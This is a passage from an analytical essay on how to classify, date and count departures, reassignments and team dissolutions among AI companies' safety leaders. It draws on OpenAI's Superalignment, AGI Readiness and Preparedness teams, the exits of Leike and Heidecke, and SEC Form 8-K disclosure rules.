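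It is also unclear who initiated Sutskever's exit. OpenAI announced that he and the company had agreed to "part ways", and mentioned a project that was personally meaningful to him. His own statement was warm about the company and its leaders. Parrino's rule would provisionally classify the exit as forced, because Sutskever was in his thirties and had no named new job. It would probably reclassify the exit as voluntary once he had founded Safe Superintelligence, his next company. In the newer database, the exit would most naturally fall under "new opportunity".

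Irani's case is a reason to be careful with that answer. A co-founder who has tried to remove the chief executive may have little future at the company but still be important enough to negotiate a friendly departure. Resignation fits his public statement best, but "unknown" is the safer entry for who initiated the departure.

### Johannes Heidecke and the reorganisation

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. In a memo seen by Wired, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would move under Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain would become interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent head.

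In the published extracts of his memo, Mark Chen explained the reorganisation but not the exit. According to PYMNTS, he wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. In a Business Insider report relayed by 程, an OpenAI spokesperson added that good safety decisions require understanding what models can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the possible effects on safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics replied that a safety team inside research would have less independence and less leverage to delay a launch.

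News outlets disagreed about whether this was a resignation or part of the restructuring, and some were inconsistent within a single article. PYMNTS described him as resigning only in its headline. The Next Web referred in its summary to the reorganisation "that follows his exit", but wrote in its first sentence that he left after the restructuring.

At least three explanations fit these facts. Heidecke may have decided to leave, and OpenAI may have reorganised around the vacancy. He may have left because he did not want to run safety under a research executive. Or OpenAI may have wanted him out and used the new structure to remove him. None of these outlets quoted Heidecke on his reasons. OpenAI chose an interim successor, which weakly suggests that it had not spent long planning to replace him, although it did have Glaese ready for the more senior post.

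The two methods from research on chief executives classify Heidecke's exit in opposite ways because they start from different defaults. Heidecke was presumably well under 60, and the coverage mentioned no illness or new job, so under Parrino's rule his exit is provisionally forced unless a further search finds an innocent explanation. Gentry and colleagues assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence of force, so under their rule Heidecke's exit is voluntary.

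exechange offers a third method, a list of nine warning signs. When a chief executive or finance chief shows six of them, it considers it highly likely that the company pushed the person out or that they felt pressure to go. Heidecke shows about five:

- The news came inside a larger announcement.
- He was presumably under 60.
- He had held the post for less than three years.
- The reports gave no clear reason for his leaving.
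- OpenAI had no permanent successor ready.

A sixth sign, a falling share price, could not apply to a company without listed shares. His score is close to the threshold, but that means little because almost any safety leader at a young AI company would meet the tests for age and length of service.

He certainly left rather than being reassigned. The record should show an exit that coincided with a reorganisation, with "unknown" for who initiated his departure. Recording it as a resignation because the word appeared in one headline would assert something nobody has established.

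His last day is also uncertain. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* put his departure at the end of July without giving a source, while Chang's story about OpenAI losing its "safety chief" gave 24 July. The newsletter may have been rounding, but if it meant 31 July, the two dates are a week apart. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* described him in its text as still "leaving", despite the headline. On 14 July 程 described him as about to leave, and by 14 August Axios listed him among those who had already left. Those two reports set firm limits on the date, but they are a month apart.

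Heidecke may have stopped running Safety Systems before his last day. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had already named Jain interim head, but Engadget's Chen expected Jain to take over after Heidecke left.

Jain's interim appointment needs a separate rule. Gentry and colleagues put interim chief executives under "other" and excluded them from their analysis, and a similar rule would be sensible here. If OpenAI appoints someone else permanently, the compiler can treat that appointment as the end of the handover that began with Heidecke's exit, so that a single vacancy doesn't count as two leadership changes. It is hard to tell when an appointment stops being interim, since by August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety" without describing the role as interim.

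### Aleksander Mądry's move out of preparedness

OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was moving from preparedness to research on reasoning. The Information made the move public the following week. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* places the decision in the week before the article's publication, and less than a week before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety on Monday 22 July, so the decision came between 16 and 21 July.

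Accounts of the move seem to conflict. The Information described OpenAI as "removing" him in its headline and "reassigning" him in its text, and CNBC used both verbs in one sentence. OpenAI told employees that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new job looked far less prominent than the old one.

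These descriptions are compatible, because a company can remove someone from one post in order to give them a larger one. "Removed" implies that the company made the decision, while "bigger role" is a judgement about the new job. Nobody disputed that he was still at OpenAI and no longer ran preparedness, which makes the move a reassignment. The record can include the disagreement over whether it was a promotion without resolving it.

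OpenAI also told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. This is nonetheless a leadership change event, because that depends on who leads the work, and he no longer leads the preparedness team. There would be no change to record if any safety work counted as a safety role.

Accounts of who took over also differ. Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work, and Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters that Altman had named Candela and Lilian Weng together. A record that allows only one successor would omit two of these three people.

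Reuters wrote that Candela and Weng would take over "in the meanwhile", which could suggest temporary cover. But Altman described the change as part of unifying the company's safety work, and that sounds permanent. Candela later held the title of head of preparedness, and OpenAI hired someone new for the post in 2026, so Mądry's role did end.

It was also briefly a quiet role change, because OpenAI had told its employees but Altman posted about it only after The Information published the story. The company may have been planning to announce it anyway. The definition does not require the compiler to guess whether it was, and marking a row "quiet" does not accuse the company of concealment.

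Under Parrino's rule, a researcher would class Mądry's move as voluntary at the third step, because he took another job in the same company, and would not investigate further. The rule is a poor guide for safety leaders, because the company can choose the new job as easily as the leader can, though it may be reasonable for a chief executive who becomes chairman.

### Whether reassignments belong in the record

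Some people would leave out reassignments, because fast-growing companies move managers often and most of these moves have nothing to do with safety policy. If every move counts, almost any framework revision will have some leadership change shortly before it. An exit is a clearer event, and the company loses the person entirely.

The better argument for excluding reassignments, it seems to me, is that outsiders learn of many of them through leaks, and leaks are not a random sample. Mądry was prominent, and The Information had a source who disagreed with the company's description of his new job. A routine reassignment of a less well-known person might never reach a reporter. If reassignments counted, a company whose employees talk to the press would seem to change its safety leaders more often than one whose employees do not.

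However, a record that leaves out reassignments misses the changes that companies announce least. Exits tend to become public eventually, because the person says goodbye to colleagues online or joins another company, but someone who changes roles internally may never mention it. Reassignment would also be the obvious way for a company to replace a safety leader without attracting attention.

Excluding internal moves would also defeat the purpose of the record. The sequence claim concerns people with a say over the safety framework, and a leader who moves to another team can lose that say as completely as one who resigns. A record of exits alone would miss three changes in posts directly concerned with safety frameworks. Mądry and then Candela moved on from leading OpenAI's preparedness work, and Sam McCandlish was replaced as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. All three stayed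 at their companies at the time.

Reassignments should count, but only when the person gave up a post whose holder would count as a safety leader if they left the company. Outsiders can check which post someone held more easily than they can judge whether a move was routine. This rule excludes moves by junior researchers without requiring anyone to guess at motives.

Promotions need separate treatment. In July 2026 Glaese and Jain each moved from one safety post to a more senior one. Read literally, the definition counts each move as a reassignment, so with Heidecke's exit, one reorganisation would count as three leadership changes. A compiler can avoid this by giving a row to the post Heidecke vacated and recording the other two moves in that row as consequences.

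Some reassignments will still go undetected, so the number in any such record is a minimum, and it will be further below the true number at companies that leak less. Compilers should therefore report exits and reassignments separately, and should not rank companies by their number of reassignments.

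## When a safety team has been dissolved

Aleksander Mądry lost his post as head of OpenAI's preparedness team in 2024, but the team continued under other people. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, which OpenAI denied. The two accounts agree on who had stopped leading the team and, broadly, on how OpenAI had divided the team's work, but not on whether what remained was still a team.

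### The five parts of a team

A safety team has five parts, which can end separately:

1. A name that the company still uses for the group.
2. A leader who runs this team in particular, not just a larger department that contains it.
3. Members who work together as one group.
4. A mandate, meaning a task for which the team as a whole is responsible.
5. A single owner for decisions about that task, who may be a person or committee outside the team.

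A company has dissolved a team when the team has neither its own leader nor its own mandate, even if the name survives and every member keeps a job. The company can do this through a merger, moving the members and mandate together into one other team, or through a dispersal, dividing them among several teams and possibly dropping part of the mandate. Renaming a team does not dissolve it, and neither does a vacancy, in which the leader leaves but the company keeps the post.

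| Change | Name | Own leader | Members together | Own mandate | Single owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Ends | Stays | Stay | Stays | Stays |
| Vacancy | Stays | Missing for now | Stay | Stays | May be missing for now |
| Merger | Usually ends | Ends | Stay | Passes whole to another team | Usually the head of the other team |
| Dispersal | Usually ends | Ends | Separate | Divided or dropped | Often ends |

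The definition rests on the leader and the mandate because a team's name and membership are poor guides on their own. A name is easy to check, but a company can keep one for a group that no longer meets, or change one for branding. Membership changes often. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to a former researcher's estimate reported by Fortune (2024). A team that loses half its members is much weaker, but it still exists if those who remain have a leader and the same mandate.

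A merger counts as a dissolution because the team no longer has a leader whose only concern is its safety work, and for the sequence claim it matters whether such a person is around to object to a new policy. Some readers will think this harsh, since the same people may be doing the same work the following week. The record can note which form the dissolution took, so that anyone who disagrees can leave the mergers out.

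The test also separates mergers of teams from changes in who manages them. When Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the company as merging safety and research. But OpenAI had not dissolved Safety Systems, the department Heidecke ran. The department kept its name and got an interim head and a new executive above it, and OpenAI was still advertising a job there in September.

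### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team had an unusually clear mandate to work out, in under four years, how to ensure the safety of AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power.

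Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. News outlets then reported that the team no longer existed. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) used "disbands" in its headline and "dissolve" in a caption, while OpenAI spoke of integrating the team's members into its other research. These descriptions are compatible, because a company can disband a team and move its members to other work.

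By the five-part test, this was a dissolution by dispersal. OpenAI stopped using the team's name, both leaders left, and no one succeeded them as head of the team. The remaining members joined broader research efforts, according to Fortune (2024). Alignment research continued, but no other team is known to have taken on the four-year goal.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI still had a single person in charge of alignment. Obsolete describes John Schulman, a co-founder who stayed until August 2024, as OpenAI's alignment lead, so he may have remained in charge of it for three months after the team was dissolved. That would not change the classification, because Schulman did not lead a Superalignment team.

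The test does not include resources because companies rarely publish how much computing power each team gets. A sixth part for resources would read "unknown" in nearly every row, and it would make a team's end depend on someone's judgement of how little is too little. Leaving resources out does have a drawback. Fortune later reported that Superalignment never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and a team without the means to do its job has arguably already lost its mandate in practice. By that reasoning, Superalignment ended well before May 2024. The broken promise is better recorded in a note beside the row.

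### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after six years. The same post made public the end of the AGI Readiness team, which he led. The Obsolete Newsletter described the news about the team as "buried" in the post, while CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns* (2024) put it first.

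Brundage understood readiness for artificial general intelligence roughly as being prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and beneficially. He thought neither OpenAI nor any of its competitors was ready. He said he left mainly for independence and the freedom to publish, and did not present the team's closure as the cause.

Brundage's message to colleagues, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, is more informative than most press reports of a team's end because he explained where each part of the team was going. The economic research team, until recently a sub-team of AGI Readiness, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Everyone else would join other teams. Brundage was also arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, the team Joshua Achiam was building.

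The economists moved as a group, but the company split up the rest of AGI Readiness, which was most of the team. The team also lost its leader and its mandate, so this was a dispersal. It would have been a merger if the whole team had gone to Chatterji.

The fifth part of the test barely applies here. Brundage said his advice was for executives and the board, and there is no public evidence that his team had decisions of its own to make. For an advisory team, a compiler should enter "not applicable" under single owner, because "ended" would suggest that OpenAI had lost someone who could approve or block something.

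The AGI Readiness projects that went to Mission Alignment also show how hard it can be to trace a mandate once a company has divided it. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too, in early 2026. The evidence about that team's purpose suggests that it was not a safety team. If so, part of AGI Readiness's work had already left the safety organisation in 2024, and a record of safety teams would not show what became of it.

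### Preparedness before the dispute

The preparedness team's history was more complicated than most coverage of the 2026 dispute suggests. That coverage treats the team as a single unit that existed until July of that year.

In April 2025, Obsolete asked OpenAI about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had recently stopped being head of preparedness. A spokesperson replied that the company had restructured its safety organisation. Preparedness work was now spread across several teams working on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months. The spokesperson said Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which safeguards were necessary.

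The change to OpenAI's preparedness team comes close to a dissolution under the five-part test. The leader had gone, OpenAI named no successor, several teams shared the work, and a committee was responsible for the decisions. But Obsolete called it a "shakeup", and there was no round of headlines saying OpenAI had disbanded the team.

The statement has an innocent reading, because the spokesperson described where the work was, which is not quite the same as where the people were. A preparedness team could still have existed while other teams did much of the testing. OpenAI also advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus equity, Fortune (2025) reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post.

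In hindsight, the ten months between Candela's announcement and Scandinaro's arrival look more like a long vacancy than a dissolution. But the advertisement does not prove that the team existed throughout, since OpenAI may have disbanded it and later decided to rebuild it. Someone compiling a record in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have entered a dissolution, and would have had to reconsider the entry the following winter. The evidence supports an entry such as "Possible dissolution; later evidence makes a vacancy more likely."

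Whether the restructuring was a dissolution or a vacancy matters for the sequence claim because OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on the same day as Obsolete's article. If it was a dissolution, OpenAI broke up the team named after the framework shortly before revising the framework. If it was a vacancy, there was still a change of leader to record, but the team continued to exist.

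### What OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about

The Financial Times reported in mid-August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Several people familiar with the matter said senior employees in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biological security and cybersecurity, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the story. Scandinaro had moved to studying the safety of AI systems that can improve themselves and train other models. The Next Web noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

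OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web and Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that it understood Scandinaro's move to be the only change to the team. The Next Web kept its original article below a note about the denial, and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

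| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relayed it | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does one person still head preparedness alone? | No, Scandinaro has moved | Names only subject leaders and Jain |
| Has OpenAI divided the work by subject? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the people responsible sit in other teams? | Yes | Does not address this |
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |

Both sides accept that the work was divided, and they directly contradict each other only about the word "disbanded". OpenAI's reply leaves open whether the members still work together. "Not disbanded" is a fair description of a team that has lost its leader if the members still share meetings, plans and a common set of tests. But if each belongs to a different team and they have only Jain in common, little remains of the team except its name.

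The two accounts could both be mostly right, although Engadget's correction seems to favour OpenAI, because a team cannot have been scattered in July 2026 if only its head changed. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. If Scandinaro spent five months coordinating people who already sat in those teams, his move could have been the only change in July, and the Financial Times could have been right about where the work was but wrong to date the whole arrangement to that month. This is a guess, though, and the newspaper's sources evidently thought something larger had happened.

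The test gives mixed results for August 2026. The team still has its name, according to OpenAI, but it has no leader of its own because Jain runs all of safety. It is not known whether the members work together. The mandate is split into at least three parts. The decisions may still have a single owner, since the three research leaders report to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group reviews the cases that fall under the framework.

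Many teams divide their work among specialists and remain teams, so the mandate is the weak point in any argument that the team has been dissolved. But such specialists normally share a manager below the head of department, and OpenAI did not name one when it had good reason to. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards a dissolution. A new head of preparedness, or proof that the three groups still plan their work together, would make a vacancy the better reading.

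The record should list Scandinaro's reassignment as established and the dissolution as disputed, and include both statements. If the codebook allows only yes or no, "yes" is slightly better, but any count that uses it should be marked as including a disputed case.

### Whether dividing the work weakens it

Dissolving a safety team does not necessarily make safety worse, and the assumption that it does probably explains some of the heated argument over the word "dissolution". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the 2026 changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI had also talked about integration in 2024.

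The Next Web took this defence seriously. A central risk team can end up filing warnings that no one acts on, and its staff can be far from the models they assess. Moving biology and cybersecurity specialists next to the engineers may get problems fixed sooner, and many security departments have reorganised this way for that reason. But no single team would then see all of a model's risks together, and the specialists would work alongside the people who want to release it.

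The Next Web also argued that a named team had been responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a critical threshold under the old structure, which probably overstates what changed in July. According to OpenAI in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group already made the judgements about safeguards, and the company paused training in August 2026, after the team's reported end. The preparedness team may have lost its most important power more than a year before its dissolution was reported.

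None of this affects how the record should classify the change. Dissolving a team can be a good idea. A compiler who enters dissolutions only when they seem harmful is assuming part of what the record is meant to help people find out.

### Meta and Google

The test also works outside OpenAI, though the cases there are borderline. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members joined the group that builds generative AI products, others moved to AI infrastructure, and Meta said that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. "Dispersal" is a more accurate term for this than "merger", even though most of the team went to one group, because that group existed to build products and did not take over the team's mandate as a whole.

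Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the team after its leader left the role, and that most of its members had moved to the trust and safety organisation. If the project reviews moved with them, this was effectively a merger, even though "split up" suggests that the team was dispersed.

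Both teams dealt largely with issues such as fairness and the responsible use of products. They belong on the same list of borderline cases as OpenAI's head of ethics, and a record limited to severe risks would leave them out regardless of how they ended.

### One event or two

Safety leaders often leave around the time their teams are dissolved, so there is a risk of double counting. In May 2024 OpenAI lost Sutskever, Leike and the Superalignment team, which a compiler could record as three events or one. If the compiler records three, someone looking for leadership changes before a framework revision would seem to have three pieces of evidence, although they all came from the same few days and very possibly from the same quarrel.

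Treating a leader's departure and the team's dissolution as one event is called bundling. It needs a rule because the two do not always happen together. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. That December, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report by The Information, the company gave up looking for a replacement and replaced the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Because OpenAI first treated Willner's departure as a vacancy and decided months later to end the team, the departure and the dissolution should count as two events.

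A workable rule is to count the change of leader and the team's end as two events if the company filled the leader's post, or tried to, before the team ended, and as one event otherwise. Outsiders can often check this, since companies advertise jobs and announce interim heads. They will miss some private searches, but when there is no evidence of a replacement or a search, it is safer to count one event, because double counting makes leadership changes look more frequent than they are.

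Under this rule, the end of Superalignment and the exits of both its leaders count as one event. Brundage's exit and the end of AGI Readiness count as a second, and Scandinaro's reassignment and the end of Preparedness, if it did end, count as a third. Counted separately, these changes would make seven events.

Bundling events can hide the order in which they happened. Lawfare wrote that Superalignment "dissolved almost instantly" once Sutskever and Leike had left, which makes the team's end sound like a consequence of their departures. Trends MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* reported that OpenAI had begun to dissolve the team weeks earlier. If so, the leaders may have left partly because the company was already dissolving their team.

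The record should therefore keep a separately dated row for each person or team, and give the rows in a bundle a shared event number. Readers can then count rows to tally people, or count event numbers to look for a pattern around framework revisions.

### Why the counts of dissolved teams differ

The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* named the same two predecessors. Calcalist also named two earlier teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, but not Superalignment.

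The outlets seem to differ because they were listing different things. The Next Web was counting safety structures. Calcalist and 华尔街见闻 both relayed a Financial Times story and named the same two teams, which 华尔街见闻 presented as remnants of OpenAI's older, research-led organisation. Mission Alignment fits that description whether or not it was a safety team. Calcalist also called the two teams "predecessors" of Preparedness, which is misleading because Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment and did not grow out of either team.

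Neither list includes the trust and safety division that OpenAI replaced in 2023. The division lost its leader and name, and three new teams took over its mandate, so it meets the test for dissolution as clearly as Superalignment does. Perhaps the lists omit it because OpenAI was expanding its safety work at the time and the change did not look like a dissolution.

| OpenAI team | The Next Web | Calcalist | Five-part test |
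|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, 2023 | Not listed | Not listed | Dissolved |
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Listed | Not listed | Dissolved |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Listed | Listed | Dissolved |
| Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Not listed | Listed | Dissolved, but probably not a safety team |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Listed | Listed | Disputed, leaning towards dissolved |

The test also gives a count of three if a compiler leaves out the disputed case and Mission Alignment, but those three are a third set of teams. Counting everything in the table gives five. The choice of list also affects which dates can be compared with OpenAI's policies. Only Calcalist's list includes a team that ended in early 2026, a few months before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework.

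## The several dates of one change

After deciding that a change happened and what kind it was, a compiler still has to choose a date for the row. A single change can have six dates, sometimes months apart.

### From the decision to the headline

Suppose a head of safety decides on 1 March to leave and tells colleagues on 10 March. A reporter publishes the news on 20 March, and the company confirms it in a blog post on 22 March. The leader hands over the team on 31 March, takes some unused holiday, and stops being an employee on 30 April. Any of these days could reasonably be called the date of the departure, and the earliest and latest are 60 days apart.

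| Date | Can outsiders usually find it? | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rarely | Did a dispute over policy come before the choice to leave? |
| Notice to staff | Only through leaks or later accounts | When could colleagues start planning around the change? |
| Role-end date | Sometimes | Did this person still have a say when the company settled the policy? |
| Last day | Often, at least roughly | Did this person still work there? |
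| Disclosure date | Usually, to the day | When did the company or the leaver choose to tell the public? |
| First-report date | Usually, to the day | When did the press first tell the public? |

A leader's formal influence over a policy ends at the role-end date. Someone who has handed over the team no longer takes part in its reviews, even if the company pays them for another month. Their practical influence may end sooner, because colleagues have less reason to defer to someone who has given notice. It can also last longer if they stay on as an adviser. Axios reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second-in-command, did this after leaving in July 2026. A compiler can't measure either effect, so the role-end date is the best marker available.

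Outsiders can first learn of a change on the disclosure date, or on the date of the first news report if that is earlier. The earlier of these is the date to use when asking whether a departure could have warned the public about a coming revision, while the question of whether a leader had been holding a revision back calls for the role-end date.

Framework revisions also have more than one date, because a company approves a new policy before publishing it. Suppose OpenAI approves a revision on 25 May, a safety leader gives up the role on 1 June, and the new text appears on 20 June. The public dates show a leadership change followed by a revision, but the leader was still in the role when the company approved the revision. Ideally a compiler would compare the role-end date with the approval date, but companies seldom publish approval dates.

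### Jan Leike's three days in May

According to Hetzner, Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, posted "I resigned" on 14 May 2024, right after Sutskever announced his own exit. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024) quotes Leike's post of 17 May: "Yesterday was my last day as head of alignment, superalignment lead, and executive". The disclosure date is therefore 14 May, and the role-end date is 16 May.

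"I resigned" sounds like a finished event, so a compiler working on 15 May could reasonably have entered 14 May as the end of Leike's role, two days too early. His later post is unusually helpful because it ties the last day to particular positions. Strictly, it does not show when his employment ended, but most readers would take 16 May as the end of both the positions and the employment, and there is no public sign that he stayed on the payroll.

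Even Leike's frank account does not give the date he decided to resign. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, which must have come by 14 May. A compiler would want to know when someone decided to leave in order to test whether they left in protest at a particular policy. Leike published his reasons three days after resigning, so nobody relying on the two-word post could have recorded a protest.

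Sources differ by a day even on the disclosure date. Hetzner dates the "I resigned" post to 14 May, and Popular Science dates it to 15 May. The most likely explanation is the time difference, since a post made late on Tuesday evening in San Francisco would appear on Wednesday in New York. A codebook can resolve this by using the time zone of the company's headquarters for all dates.

Chang's story about an OpenAI safety executive who would leave on 24 July 2026 went online at 8.31 a.m. on 9 July in Taipei, when it was still 8 July in San Francisco. Chen treats Wired's report on Johannes Heidecke, published on 10 July, as the first. If both dates are right, Chang's story came first, but a compiler should check that it is about Heidecke before entering 24 July in his row.

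### Andrea Vallone's long notice

Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy team and had been at the company for three years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She told colleagues in October 2025 that she was leaving. Wired reported this in November, when she was due to stay until the end of the year. Field (2026) reported on 15 January 2026, in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, that she had joined Anthropic. Her manager there is Leike.

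The table gives the gaps for both leaders. Vallone's are ranges, counted from the months alone, and they assume she left on 31 December as planned.

| Gap | Leike, 2024 | Vallone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From notice to staff to first public news | Unknown | 1 to 60 days |
| From first public news to last day | 2 days | 31 to 60 days |
| From notice to staff to last day | Unknown | 61 to 91 days |

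The choice between the known dates hardly matters for Leike unless a revision came out in the same week, but it can move Vallone's exit by two or three months. If OpenAI had revised its framework on 5 December 2025, her exit would have come before the revision when dated by the notice or the Wired report, but after it when dated by her planned last day.

Her role-end date could fall anywhere in that period. She may have handed over the team in October or run it until Christmas. In January she wrote that she had led the research on users in distress over the past year. That fits a late handover slightly better, but people describing a job they have just left don't usually make an exception for the last few weeks.

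The planned last day also needs checking, because people leave earlier or later than they intended. Field's story shows that Vallone had left by 15 January, but not that she left that day. A compiler who saw only the headline, which says "departed for Anthropic", might still enter that date. News stories that look back over several exits can also mislead about dates. In mid-August 2026, Axios included OpenAI's head of safety among several people who had left in the same week as its chief revenue officer. Anyone who took that literally would date Heidecke's exit about a month after it became public.

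### When a fact was true and when someone recorded it

Database designers distinguish between when a fact was true (valid time) and when someone recorded it (transaction time). A database that keeps both is "bitemporal". Payroll systems need both dates when, for instance, a manager enters a raise in June that applies from April. An auditor would need them to understand why the May payslip showed the old salary.

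A record of leadership changes has the same need. Suppose a compiler had entered Leike's resignation on 15 May 2024 and corrected the entry two days later:

| Role-end date entered | Date of entry | Date replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | 15 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 |
| 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Still current |

The upper row was wrong about Leike, but it correctly shows what the record contained on 16 May. If the compiler had overwritten it, nobody could reproduce a count made that day. Keeping old rows would also preserve the history of OpenAI's preparedness team in August 2026, which a careful compiler might have entered as dissolved and then, after the company's denial on 18 August, as disputed.

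The recorded date is easy to confuse with the disclosure date because both concern when people learned of a change. The disclosure date is the day the company or the person leaving told the public, and it is the same for every compiler. The recorded date is when a particular compiler made the entry. If someone starts compiling in December 2026, every row about 2024 will have a recorded date about two years or more after the event.

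Recorded dates are also worth keeping because people tend to look for departures after a company has loosened its framework. They may search the months before the revision more thoroughly than other months and find a reassignment that nobody had noticed. The record would then show more leadership changes before revisions even if the changes were spread evenly through the year. With recorded dates, a reader can remove the rows added after the revision and see whether the pattern remains. This doesn't work for a record compiled entirely in hindsight, because it would remove every row. The compiler of such a record has to search all months equally thoroughly and show that they did.

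### What listed companies must disclose

American securities law already sets a deadline for reporting some departures. Listed companies must report certain changes among directors and senior officers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. They must normally file within four business days of the event, according to *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale.

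When an officer resigns, the reportable event is the notice of the decision to resign, even if the officer's last day is months away. Discussing a resignation does not trigger a report. Dismissals and retirements do. So does a finance chief's move to another job in the same company, because the item concerns the position rather than the employment. This would help a compiler who has decided to include reassignments.

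According to KnowledgeLeader's *CEO and CFO Departures*, the filing must state basics such as the officer's name and the effective date, but companies vary greatly in how much more they disclose. A single filing can therefore help establish three dates: the effective date, which it states; the disclosure date, which is no later than the filing date; and the date of notice, which is no more than four business days before the filing if the company met the deadline.

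This rule could have made a large difference in Vallone's case. If OpenAI had been a listed company and she had been a covered officer, it would have had to disclose a notice given in October 2025 by 6 November at the latest. The rule would have made less difference in Leike's case. For a notice given on 14 May 2024, the deadline would have been Monday 20 May, four days after he gave up the role. So even this rule does not guarantee that the public hears of a departure before it takes effect.

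A company that appoints a new executive officer may delay the disclosure until it announces the appointment publicly, according to SEC staff answers reproduced by the accounting firm PwC. It cannot delay reporting a departure in this way.

Item 5.02 covers the departures of all directors but only some officers. Those officers are the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, anyone who performs similar functions, and the "named executive officers", whose pay the company has to itemise. The named executive officers are normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three best-paid other executive officers. An executive officer is, roughly, someone who runs a principal part of the business or makes policy for the whole company. A head of safety's departure would therefore normally be covered only if that person was an executive officer and among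 the best paid.

Item 5.02 also requires a company to describe the dispute when a director resigns over its operations, policies or practices, but not when an officer does. If a head of safety covered as an officer under the item quit in protest, the company would have to make a dated filing about the departure but would not have to mention the protest.

### Whether a stock market listing would cover heads of safety

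Both companies have taken steps towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and OpenAI announced its own submission a week later. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and applied to list on Nasdaq. A company's duty to file Form 8-K starts only when its registration takes effect.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. They are the only two of the seven co-founders whom the company counts as executive officers, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. The other five, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, have titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer but do not appear in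 the pay tables. Gerut was writing about the co-founders, so an executive officer from outside the group might have safety duties.

The post of Responsible Scaling Officer passed between Kaplan and McCandlish in October 2024. If Anthropic had already been listed then, Item 5.02 would not have required it to report the handover, because of how it currently classifies its officers. According to the filing, all co-founders receive equal compensation, so Kaplan would probably rank among the best-paid executive officers if Anthropic counted him as one.

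He arguably should count, because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, which looks much like making policy for the company. The argument against counting him is that the chief executive and the board also have authority over those decisions. Companies first make this classification themselves, and outsiders can't assume it will match the safety framework's list of offices.

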